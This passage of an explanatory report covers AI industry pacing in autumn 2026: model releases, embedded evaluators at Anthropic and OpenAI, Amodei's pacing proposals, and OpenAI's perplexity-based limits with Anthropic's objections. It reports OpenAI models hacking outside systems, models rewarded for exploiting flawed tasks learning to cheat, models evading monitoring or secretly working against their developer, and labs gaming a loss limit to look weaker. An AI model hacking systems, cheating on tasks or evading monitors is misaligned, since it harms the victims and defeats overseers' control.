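Those present drew different conclusions from it. Amodei told reporters that it was "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". The same day, OpenAI unveiled a long list of products at its developer conference, many designed to let AI work more independently. During Altman's speech, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives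 had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

Chinese developers did not sign the accord. It gives an American company worried mainly about Google or OpenAI some assurance that its rivals will have auditors, but none about how fast they will move.

### What the companies launched

The endorsements did not produce a visible pause in releases.

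| Date in 2026 | Developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 22 September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| Late September | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.1 Sol; held back GPT-6.1 Astra for missing its safety thresholds |
| 23 October | Moonshot (China) | Unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Claude Fable 5.2 and, to approved organisations, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
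| Mid-November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced a delay of at least six weeks to its next model |

The releases broke no promises, since Amodei had written that pacing would not halt technical progress and the others had promised even less. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of restraint before the end of November. The company gave a specific safety reason and did not mention the pledges, so it may well have made the same decision without them.

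Frontier AI capabilities improved faster than before. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's general index, five points above the previous best of 169. The top score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take a little over four months. Fable 5.2 came out only 48 days after Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models that had scored 169.

Two months is too short to judge the pledges by releases, although the early evidence looks bad for them. New models arrive irregularly, and a single one can raise the top score by several points. If the industry had halved its speed on the day of the essay, the top score would have risen by about 1.2 points over two months instead of 2.3, and one launch like Fable 5.2 would hide that difference. After a year the gap would be seven points, which would be much easier to detect.

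Developers also make most of the decisions that determine a model's ability long before its release. Anthropic's staff started using an early version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If Fable 5.2 followed a similar schedule, staff had a working version by the end of September, and most of its training probably took place before the essay. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it finished training the model. A change of plan in September 2026 might therefore not affect public models until well into 2027.

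A harder problem is that nobody knows how fast the companies would have gone otherwise. If AI is accelerating research as much as Amodei believes, a developer could hold back considerably and still progress faster than the old trend. It could also make no effort to slow down and attribute a slow quarter to caution. To tell these cases apart, an outsider needs to see what happens inside the companies, which is the job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators.

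### Who has let evaluators in

Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying them.

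METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes METR's access as employee-like and names SecureBio as another evaluator. Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had broken into. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be independent and should not own shares in the company they assess. METR meets those criteria more easily than Accenture, which is investing alongside the company it will evaluate.

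Six METR employees now work at Anthropic with company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that Anthropic can still require them to black out certain sensitive findings. The two accounts are compatible, but a dispute is likely over redactions, because Anthropic can use them to remove some of the evidence readers would need to check METR's conclusions, as it did with METR's October assessment.

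Anthropic's August report, which put the speed-up of its research at less than twofold, shows why giving outsiders private access is useful. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company added in the private version, which METR read, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Without an outside reader, nobody beyond the company would have known how close to twofold its staff thought the speed-up was.

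OpenAI took two months to act on Altman's pledge. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, described by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. It has also tentatively agreed to test the company's monitoring systems.
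- **Goodfire** will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- **Transluce** is the fourth.

Mowshowitz was pleased with the choice of partners and noted that no one had forced OpenAI to make the agreements. But he concluded that they fell short of what Altman had promised. Each organisation gets the access its project needs, not the general access an employee has. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. Mowshowitz hopes OpenAI will use the pilot as a step towards full access.

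The reporting rules partly support his view. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal, which gives OpenAI a reason to cooperate because a list of refusals would look bad. Still, the limit on repeating what employees say leaves Apollo in a weaker position than a colleague who overheard them.

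Google, Meta and SpaceXAI promised some form of outside evaluation when they signed the accord. Neither Hassabis nor Musk had offered employee-like access in his reply to Amodei, so Google and SpaceXAI would not be breaking a promise if they gave evaluators less access than that.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for going further. Outside groups used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. That was too late to catch something like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model can do damage while only the developer's own staff are using it. Safety also depends on how a company monitors its models and responds to warnings, which outsiders can't learn by testing the finished model. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it published this and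 has since become one, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument is still sound, because testing a model just before release can't catch failures from months earlier.

Such evaluators could also help companies forecast each other's conduct, and they would not have to be infallible. In the assurance game, a lab should test only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to test. Suppose it starts at 60%, and an evaluator inside the rival would expose a secret rush with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the lab's estimate rises to

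0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4(1 − *d*)),

which is above 75% whenever *d* is above one half. An evaluator who would catch slightly more than half of all secret rushes could be enough to change the lab's choice.

An evaluation can show rivals whether a developer is rushing only if it measures the developer's pace. METR has assessed how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating, so competitors can learn something about its pace. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards, so Anthropic may learn a great deal from them about whether OpenAI's models are safe without learning whether OpenAI is slowing down.

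### The second essay

On 30 November, the day he announced the six-week delay, Amodei published a sequel. OpenAI's leaders proposed their own limits on how far AI may exceed human ability the same day, as reported by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. In the sequel, Amodei outlines a law based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Developers would have to complete one whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents.
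2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer would have to give them roughly employee-like access.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Models that reached certain levels of ability could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

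A law like this would spare developers much of the guessing about American rivals, because the same duty would apply to them all. The fourth principle is also more concrete than anything in the September essay. Amodei wanted to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement or understanding, while still allowing companies to use AI in research in the ordinary ways they have for years. A waiting period sets a limit without requiring anyone to decide how much automation is too much.

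Anthropic will try a shorter version by itself. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Amodei called this an experiment and a "first small step". The commitment has no exception for what rivals do, so it applies even if OpenAI doesn't wait.

Anthropic is prepared to wait 14 days on its own, about a sixth to a quarter of the 60 to 90 days he proposed as a rule for everyone. The method's novelty may explain some of the gap, but fear of falling behind is a natural explanation for the rest.

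The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI, modelled how much these measures would delay automation, and Lifland (2026) reports the median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement in a model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four weeks.

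The six-week delay to the next model has a much smaller effect. Lifland describes it as a delay to pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of data, and estimates that it postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All these estimates are very uncertain, but the announcement that received the most attention probably slows progress less than the wait that looked more modest.

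The security and alignment work planned for the six weeks can still help, even if the delay hardly changes when more dangerous models arrive.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was scathing about the 14-day wait. After the first essay, he had compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50. He now thought 85 was more accurate, and that the driver needed to stop. In his example, AI needs six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off, so the waits themselves would add at most 84 days. The delay could be shorter because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait for permission to use the new one.

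### What it would take to stop

Amodei has remained opposed to a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In December, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that he would support a pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. He had given a similar answer in January, when his main doubt was about enforcement. By December he had added a first attempt at a way to verify compliance, though so far it exists only inside American companies.

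Governments have made a little progress. Amodei welcomed a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline can help after an accident, but it can't be used to confirm that a Chinese developer has stopped training.

Lifland would reverse the order. He thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. In his view, American developers should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, far more than the US lead over China allows. Amodei seems to think a domestic slowdown could be enough.

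They also disagree about how China would respond to a pause. If China would rather stop when the United States stops, as in the assurance game, seeing the United States pause first could persuade it to do the same. If China would race regardless, the United States would lose part of its lead by pausing. Lifland's plan limits that loss by allowing the Americans to resume, but they would have to recognise quickly that China was not stopping, and a lead of a few months leaves little time for a long negotiation.

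Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy as a whole. Amodei presents these voluntary steps as part of the race to the top. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and that it draws its rivals into both. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that the first race justifies the second. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can lead by example from second place, though less powerfully.

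The events of the autumn fit both halves of this criticism. OpenAI followed Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators within about nine weeks, and Altman had said he was copying Amodei's proposal. This is better evidence for a race to the top than the similar safety policies of 2023. But OpenAI adopted a narrower version of the proposal, and Anthropic raised the record for AI ability by five points in the same nine weeks.

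## OpenAI's November 2026 proposal for agreed limits, and Anthropic's answer

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Altman and Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

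*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wanted limits even on well-behaved AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." To pass the first limit, a developer would have to show that it could still reliably track what its models were doing.

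As Constantin points out, they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, read the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, since requiring a company to prove it can monitor a model before building a stronger one would be a real restriction. But nobody can comply with that requirement or break it until someone specifies the threshold and the test.

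### If the other developers refuse

Altman and Brockman argued for shared rules so that cautious companies would not fall behind, but they did not say what OpenAI would do if its competitors declined. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control by building it. If others refuse the rules, however, a less careful rival might build superintelligence first, and Altman and Brockman did not say how they would rank that outcome against the other two.

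OpenAI's policy chief had come closer to an answer in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that the company would "slow or stop" work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard if going ahead posed an unacceptable risk. He made no exception for what competitors might do. But he cited the Preparedness Framework as the source of this duty, which contains the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival is careless.

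OpenAI's conduct is better evidence. In late September the company said it had paused training of its latest models, according to The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026). Altman and Brockman wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", and no rival had agreed to pause too. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November, so the pause can't have delayed that model for long. A company willing to pause alone for a few weeks might still refuse to do so for a year. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Altman had talked to staff earlier in September about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs.

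### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which they called their "closest approximation of model IQ", and by other tests. A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next.

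Suppose a text has three tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is

e^1.39 ≈ 4.

On average, the model was as unsure as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a model that was always certain and right would score 1. Researchers usually quote the average itself, 1.39 here, and call it the loss.

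Developers measure this at the end of pretraining. Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, eight days before Altman and Brockman's essay, and published OpenAI's own figures there. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of training.

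GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. Perplexity expresses loss as a number of equally likely tokens to choose from. It was 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and 2.1 for the first models to solve open problems, and it would be about 2 in the range Pachocki gives. Small changes in loss can therefore come with very large changes in ability.

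### Why rivals might trust a number

In the assurance game, a lab holds back only if it is confident that its rival will too. A promise to stop "when models become dangerous" gives little confidence, because each company decides for itself when that is. Companies would have less to dispute if they promised to stop at a loss of 0.70, since two people who run the same test on the same model should get the same result.

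Another advantage of limiting loss is that a lab knows the loss as soon as pretraining ends, before it has taught the model to carry out long tasks. A limit on computing power would apply even earlier, but it would miss efficiency improvements that let a lab build a better model with the same chips.

Outsiders can't yet verify OpenAI's figures because they don't have the internal code used in the test. Rivals have to take the company's word for them, as they would with a promise. Embedded evaluators could run the test themselves, but Altman and Brockman did not propose this.

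Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but judged that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz writes that the graph shows a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to an unreleased model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing where rivals stand can make a close race more dangerous. Past scores also can't show whether OpenAI will stop, which a rival needs to know when deciding whether to slow down.

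### Anthropic publishes its own curve

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic twelve days after Pachocki's essay. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* called the essay a valuable contribution and published Anthropic's pretraining loss, "responding in kind". This is an unusually clear case of one developer's openness leading to another's, because Kaplan stated the reason publicly. OpenAI's example was not the only pressure, since Mowshowitz had also called on Anthropic on 30 November to publish.

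Anthropic also tests on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not how low they are. Kaplan was willing to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to basing a limit on loss.

His first was that loss misses what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for doing tasks well. He illustrated this with OpenAI's models and Anthropic's internal index of general ability:

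| Model | Loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140, according to the Japanese site oaoage. Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's and added hundreds of tests, mostly its own, so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, as the reference page *Epoch AI* explains.

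OpenAI's full curve supports Kaplan's point even more strongly. Mowshowitz noticed that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released before 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI admits it had little test data, and it may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

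Kaplan's objection rules out a limit based on perplexity alone, but OpenAI's Pachocki had proposed limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". According to Faisal, Pachocki acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

### How a lab could game the score

Even honest labs can get different scores for equally good predictions. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. The three tokens in the earlier example had a combined probability of 1/64. If another model gave the same text the same probability but divided it into six tokens, its perplexity would be 2 instead of 4. Comparing perplexities without adjusting for this would make Anthropic look closer to any limit. Measuring the loss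 per character would fix this, but the labs would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

Kaplan's second objection is that labs could deliberately game the limit, which is harder to prevent. Labs normally want a low loss, but under a limit they would gain from a high one. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Kaplan thinks a lab could change its training methods to raise the loss without making the model worse, with almost no downside.

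A lab could make its model look weaker than it is with a crude adjustment. If it cut every probability the model gave to the correct token by 10%, the loss would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.69 would then score about 0.80, worse than the first models to solve open mathematical problems. The lab could remove the adjustment after the test. An evaluator with good access would probably catch this, but might struggle to tell a suspicious choice of training data from ordinary research.

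### Would a limit push developers towards reinforcement learning?

In his third objection, Kaplan predicts how rivals would respond if the industry limited only pretraining. He expects labs to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. A model rewarded for exploiting a badly designed task can learn to cheat.

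Developers could respond this way. OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came mostly from the later stages of training. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as in the previous two, and that the speedup roughly coincided with a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

However, that shift happened without any limit, so it shows that labs can make up for slow pretraining but not that a limit would cause them to. Suppose a lab uses 60 units of computing power for pretraining and 40 for reinforcement learning, and a limit makes 20 of the 60 useless for pretraining. If the lab moves all 20 to reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning gets 50% more computing power. But the lab could also use them to serve customers. In September OpenAI was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan,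 Siddiqui reported. Reinforcement learning also builds on the pretrained model, so it may bring smaller gains if that model can't improve.

Kaplan is probably right that labs would move into reinforcement learning, because a lab that expects its rivals to do so has a strong reason to do the same. No one knows how far they would go. His evidence about flawed environments comes from his own company and doesn't establish that extra reinforcement learning is more dangerous than extra pretraining.

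Kaplan's forecast applies only to a limit on pretraining. If the limit also covered the finished model's abilities, a lab could not escape it by changing the kind of training. The forecast is therefore a weak argument against having a limit, though it is a good reason to add a second measure.

### Other yardsticks

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O’Shei, 2026) proposes testing whether a model completes tasks, stays within its permissions and behaves safely in an isolated environment.

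| Yardstick | When a lab knows the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Before training | Misses gains in efficiency |
| Loss | After pretraining | Misses reinforcement learning |
| Overall ability | After all training | Depends on the choice of tests |
| Evading monitoring | After all training | A model may hide the ability |
| Behaviour in isolation | After all training | Covers only the dangers testers think of |
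| Speed-up of AI research | After the model is in use | Very hard to measure |

The measures most closely tied to the danger come last, after the lab has built the model. Combining an early warning based on loss with a later check of the model's abilities would cover more than either alone.

Measures of ability can also give different rates of progress. Epoch AI's index shows progress speeding up by 90% in April 2024. METR's measure, the length of the tasks that models can complete, shows a 40% speedup that October. Labs that agreed to return to the earlier pace would have to slow down much more under Epoch AI's index.

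None of the measures has an obvious point at which to set the limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which perplexity.

### Silence from the other developers

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have replied publicly to OpenAI's proposal by 7 December. Ajeya Cotra of METR had hoped that other companies would follow OpenAI in publishing their figures. Altman suggested discussing perplexity under the White House accord, which Google, Meta and Musk also signed. Without these three companies, a limit would not hold for long, because Google's best model was close behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

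### Why rivals can't simply agree

In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. A pact not to build models above a certain ability could look like an agreement to limit output, because customers would get worse products than they would under competition.

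Good intentions are not a reliable defence under competition law. The National Society of Professional Engineers once banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Unlike the carmakers, who held back a public benefit, AI developers would be holding back a danger, but both cases involve rivals agreeing to restrict technical progress.

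Many industries write safety standards together, and courts generally weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. The common test of safeguards in OpenAI's proposal would probably fit that practice, but the common ceiling on ability would probably be much harder to defend.

Kaplan described a version in which each lab would adopt the limits individually. A company may decide by itself to stop at a loss of 0.70 and announce it, but the legal risk grows if it adds "provided our rivals do the same". In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Valassis, a printer of newspaper advertising inserts, for using a call with analysts to describe how it would end a price war if its only rival cooperated. Regulators objected to the invitation alone. The case was about prices, so it is not a close precedent for safety. Still, a lab needs a conditional promise to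 persuade a wary rival, and that kind of promise most resembles an invitation to collude.

The president's signature on the White House accord doesn't exempt the companies from these rules. Congress could grant an exemption, and the Defense Production Act already gives some legal protection to voluntary agreements the government sponsors for national defence. A law that set the same limit for everyone would avoid the problem, because companies obeying a law are not making an agreement with each other. Altman and Brockman did not ask for such a law in their essay, but in September Lehane had urged Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements.
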